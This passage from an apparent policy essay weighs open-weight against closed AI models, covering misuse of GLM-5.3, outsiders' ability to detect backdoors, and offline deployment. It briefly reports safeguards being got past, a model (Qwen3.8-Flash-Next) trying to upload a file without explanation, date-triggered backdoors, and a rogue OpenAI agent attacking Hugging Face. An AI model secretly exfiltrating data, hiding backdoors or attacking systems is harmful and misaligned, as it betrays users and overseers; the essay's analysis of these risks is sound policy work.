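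Much of the debate about open-weight models concerns misuse rather than backdoors. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but CAISI had also judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. These findings are a serious argument against releasing such weights, and they would apply equally to an American release. They don't support banning American companies from using the model, because criminals abroad would still have their copies.

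### The case for open weights

Defenders of open weights reply that outsiders can inspect closed models even less. For example, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own machines but reached those from OpenAI and Anthropic through hosted services, where an outside tester normally cannot scan the weights or confirm that customers get the same model. Outsiders found both the Qwen upload attempt and DeepSeek's less secure code in downloaded copies, and others could test the same weights. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best available.

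But people who are free to inspect a model may still be unable to understand it. Outsiders had full access to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and still could not establish why it tried to upload a file. The evidence supports the claim that open weights help people find and reproduce faults that occur often enough to measure, but not that someone would find a backdoor just because anyone can look.

Closed models have some advantages of their own. The operator can search the training data and can withdraw a model if someone finds a backdoor. These advantages help only if the operator is honest and competent.

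Running a model offline gives some protection, because the model can't send data anywhere and its developer can't contact it. Rescorla considers local models somewhat safer than hosted ones for similar reasons, but warns that they may still behave maliciously if an untrusted party trained them. An offline model can still write insecure code or have a backdoor triggered by a date. Many of the most useful agents also need access to email or the web.

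Open models also help defenders. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, reports that the Chinese model helped Hugging Face contain an attack by a rogue OpenAI agent. A ban could deprive defenders of such help, though the episode is not evidence that GLM-5.2 is free of backdoors.

Supporters of restriction and defenders of open weights could agree on building more models that people have reason to trust. Rescorla recommends having trusted developers of both hosted and open-weight models. The House committees want an American alternative because they found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance. If an American developer released only the weights, American courts could reach the developer, but its customers would be no better able to check the model. Customers would also need the training data and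 checkpoints, as with OLMo, to investigate suspicious behaviour themselves.
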